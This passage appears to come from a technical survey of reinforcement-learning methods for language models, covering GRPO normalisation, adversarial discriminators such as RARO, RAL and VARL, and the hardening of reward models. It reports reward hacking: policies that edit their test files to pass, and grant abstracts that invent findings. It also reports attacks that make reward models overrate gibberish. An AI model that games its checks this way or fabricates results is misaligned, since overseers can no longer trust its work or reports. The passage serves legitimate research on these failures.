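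Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also fail. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of outputs had the correct format with ordinary GRPO, and none did without the division. Normalising each reward separately before adding them raised this to 81%. The division may therefore help when rewards have different spreads, even if dividing their sum is a crude way to balance them.

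### Prompts with no variance at all

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantage is zero divided by zero, and implementations set it to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Such a group uses computation without training the policy. With 16 answers per prompt, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time fails on all 16 in 85% of groups. At a 50% success rate, all 16 answers almost never get the same reward.

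*DAPO* (2025) describes dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using a fixed program to check the answers. They added their changes one at a time, and dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, from 42 to 50 on a competition test. The number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training, so without the filter the useful part of each batch kept shrinking.

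The filter can't create a gradient for a prompt that the policy never solves. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the filter for concentrating training on prompts of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling hard prompts more. At a 1% success rate, raising the group size from 16 to 64 increases the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 47%. The filter also requires more computation, and *COPO* (2025) reports that it discards a large share of small models' samples. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found in one comparison that accuracy peaked around step 75 and that the filter then limited further improvement.

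*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. At a 1% success rate with 16 answers per group, the average advantage of a wrong answer becomes about seven times as large, while that of a right answer hardly changes. The claim is true per answer, because dynamic sampling discards groups that contain only wrong answers with zero advantage. But the advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, so the total push in each direction is the same as before.

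A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so this filter would keep the group with scores between 0.0009 and 0.0012. Developers who want to discard such groups need to choose a threshold, ideally based on the size of the reward model's errors.

### Binary judges

A frozen language model can also serve as the evaluator by answering a yes-or-no question about an output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares two such judges in training a model to predict what a terminal, website or other environment will show after an agent acts.

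The first judge compared the environment's real response with two predictions, one from the current policy and one from the policy's initial version, and chose the closer one. The policy earned 1 if its own prediction won and 0 otherwise. Training converged slowly, which the Qwen team attribute to the sparse reward and to the judge's unstable choices when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. The fixed opponent may also be a problem, because a policy that improves enough should win almost every comparison and so earn a reward of 1 nearly every time.

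The second judge decided whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training barely converged with this reward, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. When a prediction is almost identical to the real response, the judge has no basis for its decision. A GAN's discriminator can settle at 0.5 here, but a judge forced to say yes or no gives some good predictions a 1 and others a 0.

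Training was stable when the judge instead scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with a program checking some of the answers. This design differs from the binary ones in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that having only two reward values was the problem. DAPO's binary reward worked well with a reliable checker.

An unreliable judge is hard to detect from the reward variance. If a judge decides at random, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both rewards, so dynamic sampling keeps nearly all of them. The standard deviation is usually close to its maximum of 0.5, and normalisation gives the group a full-size update, even though the rewards are unrelated to which answers are better.

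## What happens when a language model and its discriminator are trained together?

A discriminator that keeps training on the policy's latest answers can correct mistakes that the policy has started to exploit, whereas a frozen evaluator can't. But the two models then form a game, as in a GAN, and their training may cycle.

SeqGAN, which Yu and colleagues published in 2017, was an early attempt to train a text generator together with a discriminator. Sampling a word blocks the pathwise gradient, so SeqGAN used the discriminator's probability that a sequence was real as a reward and trained the generator with a policy gradient. The discriminator judged only complete sequences. To estimate the value of a single word, SeqGAN completed the sequence several times from that word and averaged the scores.

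Caccia and colleagues questioned the value of text GANs in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018). Text GANs could write more convincing sentences than an ordinary model trained only to predict the next word, but with less variety. Lowering the ordinary model's sampling temperature has the same effect, because it makes likely words even likelier. When they compared the models across many temperatures, the ordinary ones offered better quality for the same variety.

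*Fine-tuning Language Models with Generative Adversarial Reward Modelling* (2023) revived the idea for large language models, with a discriminator in place of human preference labels, but its results were preliminary. By 2025, reinforcement learning had greatly improved language models in mathematics and programming, where a verifier, usually a program, can check each answer. Most kinds of writing have no verifier but do have plenty of good examples for a discriminator to learn from, so interest in adversarial training grew that year. The discriminator can now also start as a capable pretrained language model, whereas SeqGAN's networks were small and learned only from the text in their training set.

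### Learning from examples alone

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) describes GAD, a method for training a student model to copy a proprietary model from its answers, without access to its probabilities. A discriminator learns to score the proprietary model's answers above the student's, and the student learns to raise its own score. Ye and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation.

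Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model as both policy and discriminator, a method they call RARO. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The discriminator, which they call a relativistic critic, receives that answer alongside an expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The discriminator gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, and the policy gets 1 if the discriminator picks wrongly. In a tie, each gets a fixed fraction.

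The tie option solves a problem that Alibaba's Qwen team had with its yes-or-no judge, which had no basis for deciding once an output closely matched the real one. If the discriminator gets a reward of 0.55 for a tie, it does best by picking an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. Once the policy matches the expert and has nothing left to learn, every comparison should end in a tie, which gives all the answers the same reward and makes the gradient vanish.

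A RARO model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 54.4% of puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, compared with 40.7% after supervised training on the same examples and 57.7% after reinforcement learning with a verifier. A RARO model with 7 billion parameters solved 57.5% of a set of general mathematics problems, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without a verifier and 66.2% with one. GPT-5 preferred its poems to the expert's in 25% of comparisons, up from 5.9% after supervised training. Training on mathematics was smooth. In the poetry runs, the rewards of both roles oscillated, and the validation score rose overall but also oscillated.

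In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar adapted AIRL to language models. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a discriminator on written reasoning and uses its logit as the reward. The discriminator can score the end of an answer, every fifteenth token or every token. *rePIRL* (2026) likewise alternates between updating a policy and updating a reward model that scores reasoning steps.

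R-AIRL with the best scoring interval beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Scoring only the end was usually best. On grade-school mathematics, one model with 7 billion parameters reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the end, 70.1% after supervised training, and 38.4% when the discriminator scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failure of per-token scoring to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. A reward computed from the correct final answer beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

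The most recent and simplest of these systems is Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026). It trains a separate language model, the judge, to reply with a single token that marks an answer as a reference or as the policy's. The policy's only reward is the probability the judge gives to the "reference" token. The paper tests RAL on three tasks that have verifiers, but does not use the verifiers in training. The table shows accuracy on new problems, except for Countdown, a version of the number puzzle written as code, where it shows an average reward that includes partial credit.

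| Training signal | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Countdown | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier × judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Judge the size of the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The discriminator's reward works well on multiplication because each problem has only one correct answer. If the policy finds that answer with probability p, the optimal discriminator gives it a reward of 1/(1 + p) and gives every wrong answer 0. The reward for the correct answer is 0.91 when p is 0.1 and 0.53 when p is 0.9, so the discriminator's reward equals a verifier's reward multiplied by a factor that never falls below one half. At p = 0.9, even this optimal discriminator can tell the policy's answers from the references only 55% of the time, but its reward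 still completely separates right answers from wrong ones. Bou and colleagues saw this in practice, where the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% while its scores continued to track the size of the policy's errors.

The comparison with the verifier is less clear than it looks in the table. The judge-only runs trained for longer than the verifier runs, and the supervised models had to answer without reasoning first. On the molecular formulas, a correct answer normally has one standard written form, so multiplying the verifier's reward by the judge's score should give all the correct answers to one problem the same reward. RAL divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels this common factor. The "verifier" and "verifier × judge" runs should then have received nearly identical training signals, yet their scores differ by almost 10 points. If chance can produce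 a gap this large, the judge's 14-point lead over the verifier is weak evidence that its reward is better.

Bou and colleagues also compared a judge that keeps learning with a frozen one. They prompted a policy for a scientific abstract without naming a field, while all the references came from biomedicine. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew the field and saw a real abstract beside each generated one. The reward it gave rose throughout training, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With the co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first, then recovered. The two runs differed in more than co-training, because the frozen judge compared pairs and gave only zeros and ones.

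### Adding a discriminator to a verifier

A verifier checks whether an answer is right and ignores everything else about it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a discriminator to cover what the verifier ignores. In their method, VARL, the policy's reward is

reward = D(answer) if the answer passes the verifier, and 0 if it fails

where D is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator therefore trains only on answers that pass, so it can't succeed by learning to spot obvious failures.

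On a set of faulty programs with human corrections, VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's repair rate from 50% to 65%. Training on the verifier alone raised accuracy about as much, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human corrections. Training on the discriminator alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

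In the second experiment, which uses a different version of Countdown, the model returns its solution together with the file that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the test. Training on the verifier alone quickly taught a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. Penalising its KL divergence from the supervised model left the cheating rate above 96% at every penalty strength. VARL reduced the cheating rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

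Cheating began to spread early in the VARL run, around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the policy. They had deliberately included cheating in 10% of the demonstrations. If all of the policy's passing answers cheated, the optimal discriminator would score a cheating answer at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, and an honest one at 1, so an honest success would receive eleven times the reward. By the same formula, this advantage disappears when a tenth of the passing answers cheat. The VARL policy cheated less often than that, so it did not simply reproduce the demonstrations.

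Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference for program repair, but on Countdown it still rewarded cheating. With addition, a cheating answer gets at least 1 from the verifier, which is the most an honest failure can get from the discriminator.

In the third test, models with 8 billion parameters wrote short stories. The "verifier" was another language model, which compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the rate at which a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the model's story from 2% to 22%. Models trained on the verifier alone did slightly better, but more than half of their stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. This comparison favours VARL somewhat, because VARL's discriminator read summaries of each story's plot, style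 and tone, which overlap with the measured features.

### Which divergence does the reward reduce?

Damani and colleagues chose D itself as the reward, partly because they found that it corresponds to minimising the Vincze-Le Cam divergence. The value of the objective does correspond to this divergence, but the policy's update follows a different one.

Let P be the distribution of the demonstrations and Q that of the policy's passing answers, since the discriminator trains on no others. With the optimal discriminator, P/(P + Q), the average score of a passing answer is

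m = Σ Q · P/(P + Q) = ½ − Δ/4, where Δ = Σ (P − Q)²/(P + Q)

Δ is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap. It already appeared in the loss of the least-squares GAN. If the discriminator could adjust instantly as the policy changed, raising m would reduce Δ.

During the policy's step, however, the discriminator stays fixed. As with the −log D loss, finding the divergence means differentiating with D held constant. The gradient of the average score is then Σ D ∇Q, and this equals the gradient of

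−KL(P ‖ (P + Q)/2)

because differentiating this expression with respect to Q(x) gives P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), which is D(x). The gradient of ½ − Δ/4 is Σ D² ∇Q instead. A developer who wanted to reduce the Vincze-Le Cam divergence would therefore have to reward D².

With the fair coin as the demonstrations and the biased coin as the policy, D is again 0.357 for heads and 0.833 for tails. The average score is 0.405, and Δ is 0.381, which agrees with the formula for m. As the probability of heads rises, the claimed objective changes at a rate of 0.357² − 0.833², or −0.57, whereas the gradient the policy receives is 0.357 − 0.833, or −0.48.

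An appendix by Damani and colleagues compares D with three other rewards. The last column, added here, gives the divergence that each reward reduces when the discriminator is fixed. M is the even mixture of P and Q, and H² is the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(PQ).

| Reward | Limits | Average with the optimal D | Divergence that the update reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, log(D/(1 − D)) | none | −KL(Q‖P) | KL(Q‖P) |
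| −log(1 − D) | at least 0 | log 2 − KL(Q‖M) | 2 JS(P, Q) |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | at least 0 | 1 − H² | 2H² |
| D | between 0 and 1 | ½ − Δ/4 | KL(P‖M) |

Both calculations give the same divergence, up to a constant factor, for the logit and the square root, but not for the other two.

The distinction matters only if the policy can't match the demonstrations, because both Δ and KL(P‖M) are zero when it does. Suppose the demonstrations contain two equally common kinds of answer. A policy that produces only one kind has a Δ of 0.67, and so does a policy that produces both kinds equally often but half of whose answers are of neither kind. KL(P‖M) is 0.14 for the first policy and 0.29 for the second. VARL's update therefore penalizes producing answers unlike the demonstrations twice as much as leaving out one kind of answer, although the claimed objective penalizes them equally.

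The logit could reward wrong answers more than correct ones. If D is 0.1 for a correct answer, the logit is −2.2, while a wrong answer earns 0. The policy would then earn more by failing the verifier, much as a robot with a negative reward does better by falling over. Damani and colleagues also wanted a bounded reward because very large rewards make the policy gradient noisy.

But a bounded reward can still go flat. If the passing answers and the demonstrations do not overlap, the optimal discriminator gives every passing answer a score of 0. Δ is then 2 and KL(P‖M) is log 2, which are their maximum values, and neither has a gradient. Multiplying by the verifier's reward makes this worse. With a pass rate of α, the policy's full gradient is

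m ∇α − α ∇KL(P‖M)

The first term pushes the policy to pass the verifier more often, and its strength is the average score m. If the discriminator never mistakes the policy's answers for human ones, m is zero and the policy also loses the verifier's signal.

The advantage shrinks gradually as D approaches zero. If half of a group's answers pass and each passing answer has D = 0.001, the passing answers get an advantage of 0.0005, compared with 0.5 from the verifier alone. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the difference, but VARL omits this step. Adam could compensate only if the rewards shrank equally on every prompt. The good results on program repair suggest that the discriminator rarely reached this state. Damani and colleagues took several precautions against it.

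### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

When the discriminator received full stories instead of summaries, it learned to rely heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories then fluctuated widely during training, and the verifier's reward was lower than with summaries.

This is close to the Dirac-GAN, with length as the single generated number. If the policy's stories are shorter than human ones, the discriminator learns to score longer stories as more human, and the policy writes longer ones. The discriminator keeps favouring length until the policy overshoots, and then the discriminator has to reverse. A policy gradient estimates the generator's direction differently, but it does not stop the rotation. The summaries hid length, so the discriminator had to use other differences. Summarising works only if the developers know which features to hide, and the discriminator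 cannot detect any fault that the summary omits.

A discriminator trained to separate expert reasoning from the policy's may learn only the expert's style. To counter this shortcut, Fanconi and colleagues labelled the policy's reasoning as good whenever it reached the same final answer as the expert's, so the policy's style appeared under both labels. They also corrupted some expert solutions, for example by changing a number, and labelled these as bad.

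| Labels | Accuracy of the policy | How well the reward separates right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31% | 62% |
| Policy counts as good if its answer agrees | 56% | 77% |
| Agreement, plus all corruptions | 56% | 85% |

The last column gives the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one. In the same experiments, which used a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, adding the new labels raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.54. This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers that a discriminator can learn the wrong difference and that better labels can prevent it. However, when a problem has one correct answer, agreement with the expert's answer provides nearly the same information as a verifier, so the experiment supports labelling by correctness more than learning without a verifier.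 The labels also explain why the reward remains useful after training. GAIL's discriminator ends at 0.5 everywhere if the policy succeeds, but this one still separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Choosing the best of 16 answers by its score improved accuracy in 26 of 27 tests.

Bou and colleagues kept most shortcuts out of the judge's input. On Countdown, the judge saw only the arithmetic expression and a note on whether the policy had changed the test file. They observed little cheating, but the note made cheating trivial to detect because no reference contained a changed file. They also point out that their policy, unlike the one in the VARL experiment, had not seen examples of cheating.

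The hardest task was to write abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who compared each generated abstract with the real one mistook the generated one for real 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged over five language-model judges, the rate was lower, at 35%. Later in training, the abstracts began to describe preliminary findings and propose experiments that followed from them. Since the policy received only the title, it must have invented these findings. Real abstracts contain such findings, so including them makes an abstract look more real, and the judge's reward does not depend on whether they are true.

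### Replay and recurring tricks

All four of these systems keep old outputs for the discriminator to counter forgetting. R-AIRL stores the 50 most recent batches. VARL draws half of each batch of policy outputs from recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier ones. RARO takes half of its comparisons from the whole history of training. RAL reuses old outputs only for the grant abstracts.

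Only Cai and colleagues report what happens without replay. The policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the discriminator could no longer detect it. On the mathematics problems, removing replay lowered the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from any change they tested.

| RARO on mathematics | Accuracy |
|---|---|
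| Complete method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time instead of pairs | 36.9% |
| Discriminator answers without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the drops from using separate models or removing ties could be due to chance. The differences among the last three rows are also too small to rank those changes.

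Replay does not stop every cycle. On the grant abstracts, the judge's accuracy on the policy's current outputs repeatedly fell and recovered. Its accuracy on old outputs stayed high, so forgetting evidently doesn't explain these swings. Bou and colleagues interpret them as progress: the policy finds a new way to look real, and the judge then learns to detect it. The abstracts did improve over the run, which supports this interpretation. But the rate at which the policy fooled other judges also fluctuated, so some of the movement was probably instability. To smooth the reward, Bou and colleagues scored answers with a slowly updated average of the judge's parameters. Averaging may also add delay, which makes the orbit grow in the Dirac-GAN.

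VARL's swings in story length fit the same pattern. The standard method included replay, but storing old stories of many different lengths does not determine how quickly the discriminator reverses its length preference.

### Is the discriminator too weak or too strong?

Researchers disagree about which model tends to fall behind. Fanconi and colleagues argue that a discriminator updated only once per policy update lags behind the policy, which makes its reward noisy and easy to exploit. They update the discriminator three times per policy update, at twice the policy's learning rate, after a 250-step warm-up in which only the discriminator trains.

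*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) makes the opposite diagnosis. It trains a model to play chords along with a live melody, and adds a discriminator because a reward for harmony alone encourages simple, repetitive chords. The discriminator tended to get ahead of the policy, so it is updated less often. VARL and RAL limit discriminator updates for the same reason. VARL warms up its discriminator for only 20 steps, then trains it only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%. RAL skips updates to its judge when the judge's average accuracy exceeds a limit, usually 75%, but still trains it after a set number of skips.

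The published ablations do little to settle this. Fanconi and colleagues varied the limits on the reward, the number of answers per prompt and the labels, but not the number of discriminator updates. Accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% whatever the limits, and no limit gave higher accuracy than having none. Damani and colleagues tested the form of the reward and the discriminator's input, but did not report runs without the warm-up or the accuracy limit.

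RARO comes closest to a direct test. It updates both roles in one batch and balances them by weighting their losses. On poetry, weights of 4/5, 2/3 and 1/3 for the policy gave validation scores of 64.0, 68.8 and 66.2. The middle weight scored highest, but scores on this task oscillated during training, so differences of a few points may mean little. In RAL, a larger judge usually led to a better policy, though the limit on the judge's accuracy remained in place. A larger judge should be better at telling the two sources apart, so this result also counts against the view that a strong discriminator is harmful in itself.

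Both diagnoses could be right, because the discriminators have different tasks. R-AIRL's discriminator may well need extra training, because it is hard to distinguish good reasoning from bad when both are written in the same style. A discriminator that only has to recognise the policy's writing has an easier task and may soon be almost perfect. A warm-up makes this more likely, because the policy does not change while the discriminator trains, as in Arjovsky and Bottou's tests with frozen generators.

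The form of the reward also affects how much the policy learns. Suppose three correct answers have logits of −4.5, −4 and −3.5. R-AIRL uses the logit as the reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so these differences produce a full-size update. VARL uses D, which is 0.011, 0.018 and 0.029, and does not divide, so its policy learns very little from them. R-AIRL can lose differences too, because it clips the logits. With a limit of 5, one of those tested, logits of −8, −7 and −6 would all become −5, leaving no difference to learn from. Within the limit, an overconfident discriminator is a greater danger to VARL than to R-AIRL, which is more at risk from an undertrained one because the division also enlarges meaningless differences. RAL uses D as the reward, like VARL, but divides by the standard deviation, like R-AIRL.

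Measuring the gradient or the reward variance within each group would test this explanation, but the four papers mostly report average rewards, discriminator accuracy and task scores. Bou and colleagues come closest, observing that more groups had unequal rewards with a judge than with a verifier. They suggest this as a reason the judge did better on molecular formulas, but they don't report the number of such groups. A judge that returns a probability will also almost always give two different answers different scores, whether or not one is better.

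Discriminator accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements. A value near 50% may mean that the policy's outputs match the examples or that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart. Fanconi and colleagues warn that a value near 50% is a good sign only when the policy's accuracy on new problems also rises. In their runs, especially those with a score for every token, the learned reward sometimes improved while the policy's accuracy on new problems did not.

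## Does training a reward model against exploits improve or damage its signal?

Developers who prefer a frozen reward model to a discriminator that keeps training can still correct some of the reward model's errors by hardening it. Hardening here means retraining the model on answers it overrated, now labelled as worse than ordinary ones. The policy then learns from the retrained model, which stays fixed.

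Hardening is meant to reduce reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning was close to

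d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4. Beyond the peak the gradient is misleading, because following it lowers the gold score.

Removing misleading gradients could cause other problems. If the retrained model's scores differ less among the policy's answers, the policy gradient shrinks, because the spread of the rewards bounds its size. If the scores instead change abruptly between acceptable answers and exploits, the gradient could become noisy.

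### Finding overrated answers through disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for overrated answers with a method called Adv-RM. It uses the reward model under attack, R₁, and a second reward model, R₂, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking policy to maximise

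R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ exceeds the average score that the initial policy's answers get on the same prompt. Below that threshold the attacker receives a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, for a reason that two answers can illustrate. Suppose R₁ and R₂ give one answer 5 and 1, and another 0.5 and −3. With λ = 1 the attacker earns 4 for the first and 3.5 for the second, so it prefers an answer that both models rate above average. With λ = 10 it earns −5 and 30.5, and so looks for answers that R₂ considers terrible. In a test with a gold reward model, equal weights reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

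They then attacked three leading reward models, and all were vulnerable. An attack succeeded if the reward model ranked the attacker's answer above the other answer and the judge ranked it below.

| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27B | 100% | 99% | repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 24% | has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
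| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 82% | has no punctuation |

These percentages describe answers that the attacker was trained to find, so they don't show how often ordinary answers are overrated. The human figures also come from only about 50 comparisons per model. The low figure for Llama 405B on the second model may mean that the attacks fooled the judge too.

To harden a model, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the answers on which R₁ and R₂ disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with an above-average answer from the initial policy, marked the attacker's answer as the worse one, and retrained the reward model from scratch on the original data plus about 1,000 such pairs. No person checked the labels. Disagreement is a reasonable substitute for human checking only when it is large, because its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but −0.05 among ordinary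 ones. The search also misses answers that both models overrate. Adding more pairs than that made the final policy worse, which they suspect is because the attacks are too similar to one another.

With human preference data, policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the gold-model test, hardening raised the highest score only slightly, so its main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Policies trained against the hardened model also learned at least as much as the others under a policy-gradient method that doesn't divide by the spread of each group's rewards, which is evidence against severe flattening of the reward signal. Two rounds of hardening tripled the total computation.

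### Which hardening losses favour flat scores?

Adv-RM also trains on ordinary comparisons, which a flat reward model, one that gives every answer the same score, can't fit. When two answers get the same score, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 and its slope with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.5, so training pushes the scores apart. Other hardening methods use losses that a flat model would minimize.

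Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, hardened search models as well as reward models, since both give a text a score that an attacker may try to raise. One of their losses takes an answer x, makes a damaged copy x̃ by scrambling characters, swapping tokens or inserting an irrelevant sentence, and adds

w · max(0, r(x̃) − r(x))²

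to the usual loss, where w is a weight. This penalty is zero if the damaged copy scores no higher than the original, and therefore also if every answer gets the same score. Halving all the scores cuts it to a quarter. Only the preference loss, which still requires gaps between good and bad answers, works against this pull towards small differences.

Another of their methods shifts the numerical representation of the tokens by a small amount ε in the direction that most increases the preference loss. If Δ is the gap between two answers' scores and g is how steeply that gap changes with the representation, the loss on the shifted input is roughly −log σ(Δ − εg). This is the margin loss from earlier, with εg as the margin. Training can lower this loss by reducing g or by widening Δ. Doubling every score doubles both Δ and εg, so the method does not generally keep scores small and might increase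 the reward variance.

Tamber and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter reward models against attacks that could make up to 512 successive edits to a rejected answer. An attack succeeded if the edited answer outscored the preferred one. For inserted sentences, the table gives the share that raised a good answer's score.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Hardened against gradient-guided swaps | Several methods combined |
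|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits to characters and words | 93.3% | 73.7% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradient | 95.3% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Inserted irrelevant sentence | 2.33% | 2.04% | 0.03% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 63.3% | 63.2% | 62.9% |

The combined method cost little accuracy, but an attacker allowed that many plausible word swaps still nearly always succeeded.

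They then trained Llama policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same sizes, with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained with the hardened models tended to stay closer to their starting point. For the 8-billion-parameter policies, a language-model judge compared answers to about 1,800 prompts. At the weaker penalty, the policy trained with the medium-strength hardened model won 46.3% of comparisons, and the policy trained with the ordinary model won 42.6%. At the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are small but statistically significant.

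The experiment can't show whether hardening flattened the rewards, because Tamber and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores using their mean and standard deviation on the initial policy's answers, then normalised the advantages across each batch. If hardening had cut every gap between scores to a tenth of its size, these steps would have restored it. The policies also drifted less, but this could be because they found fewer exploits or because their rewards gave them a less consistent direction.

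### Correcting errors in both directions

Adv-RM only lowers scores that are too high. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which also raises scores that are too low. REFORM generates an answer with a policy trained to give good answers. At each step it picks, from the policy's most likely tokens, one that keeps the reward model's score low. The result should be a good answer with a low score. With a second policy, trained on reversed preferences, it picks tokens that keep the score high, which produces bad answers with high scores.

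REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, where the Bradley-Terry loss has saturated. When the good answer scores 5 points above the bad one, for example, the slope of the loss is only 0.007. If REFORM finds a variant of the good answer that scores 1 point below the bad one, the slope for the new pair is 0.73. Pathmanathan and Huang kept only variants that reversed the ranking, and the new pairs enlarged each dataset by about a tenth.

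On average, the hardened models lost less accuracy when test answers contained padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters, although they did slightly worse on capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs. Policies trained with PPO against the hardened model produced text about as readable and varied as before and were rated slightly less harmful. These results show no sign of a damaged gradient, but the tests measure the finished policy and might miss slower learning.

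All these methods correct only the kinds of error that their search can find. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that some meaningless text outscored good answers on a top-ranked reward model, even though random text scored low. The paper left hardening reward models against such text to future work.

### A game between an error writer and a reward model

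Adv-RM hardens the reward model in separate rounds. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) instead alternate between training the attacker and the reward model. In their method, APRM, the attacker is a generator that rewrites a correct step from a mathematical solution to include an error. A process reward model then labels the rewritten step correct or incorrect. A program determines the true label by comparing the rewritten step with the original.

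| Rewritten step | Reward model's label | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | correct | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | incorrect | 0 | 1 |
| Still correct | correct | −1 | 1 |
| Still correct | incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator can stall if the reward model catches every error, because all wrong steps then earn 0 and the generator gets no gradient towards subtler errors. This resembles a GAN with a perfect discriminator, except that here developers keep the reward model. Its judgements would still be usable, but it would stop receiving harder examples.

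The game could also cycle. Juneja and colleagues therefore give each player a penalty for moving away from its initial policy and a bonus for keeping its choices random, and update both with optimistic gradient steps. They prove that such steps converge to the game's unique equilibrium, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, if the game is strongly monotone. To define this, let z describe both players' policies and let F(z) combine the gradients of their losses. For some positive μ and every pair of points z and z′, the condition is

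(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ μ‖z − z′‖²

It means small steps along −F bring any two starting points closer together. In the Dirac-GAN near its solution, the left side is zero, because pure rotation keeps points the same distance apart. The proof also requires that F differ between any two points by at most L times the distance between them, and that the step size be at most μ/L². If L is 1 and μ is 0.01, the step size can't exceed 0.01.

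Juneja and colleagues argue that their penalties make the game strongly monotone because they make each player's objective strongly concave (curved downwards everywhere). That reasoning holds for a zero-sum game with a simple payoff, but not in general. Suppose one player chooses x to maximise xy − 0.05x² and the other chooses y to maximise xy − 0.05y². Each objective is strongly concave in the player's own number, yet if both start at 1 and follow their gradients, x and y grow without limit. APRM isn't zero-sum, because when a wrong step gets past the reward model instead of being caught, the generator gains 1 and the reward model loses 2. Strong monotonicity is therefore a further assumption, which may not hold if the penalties are weak.

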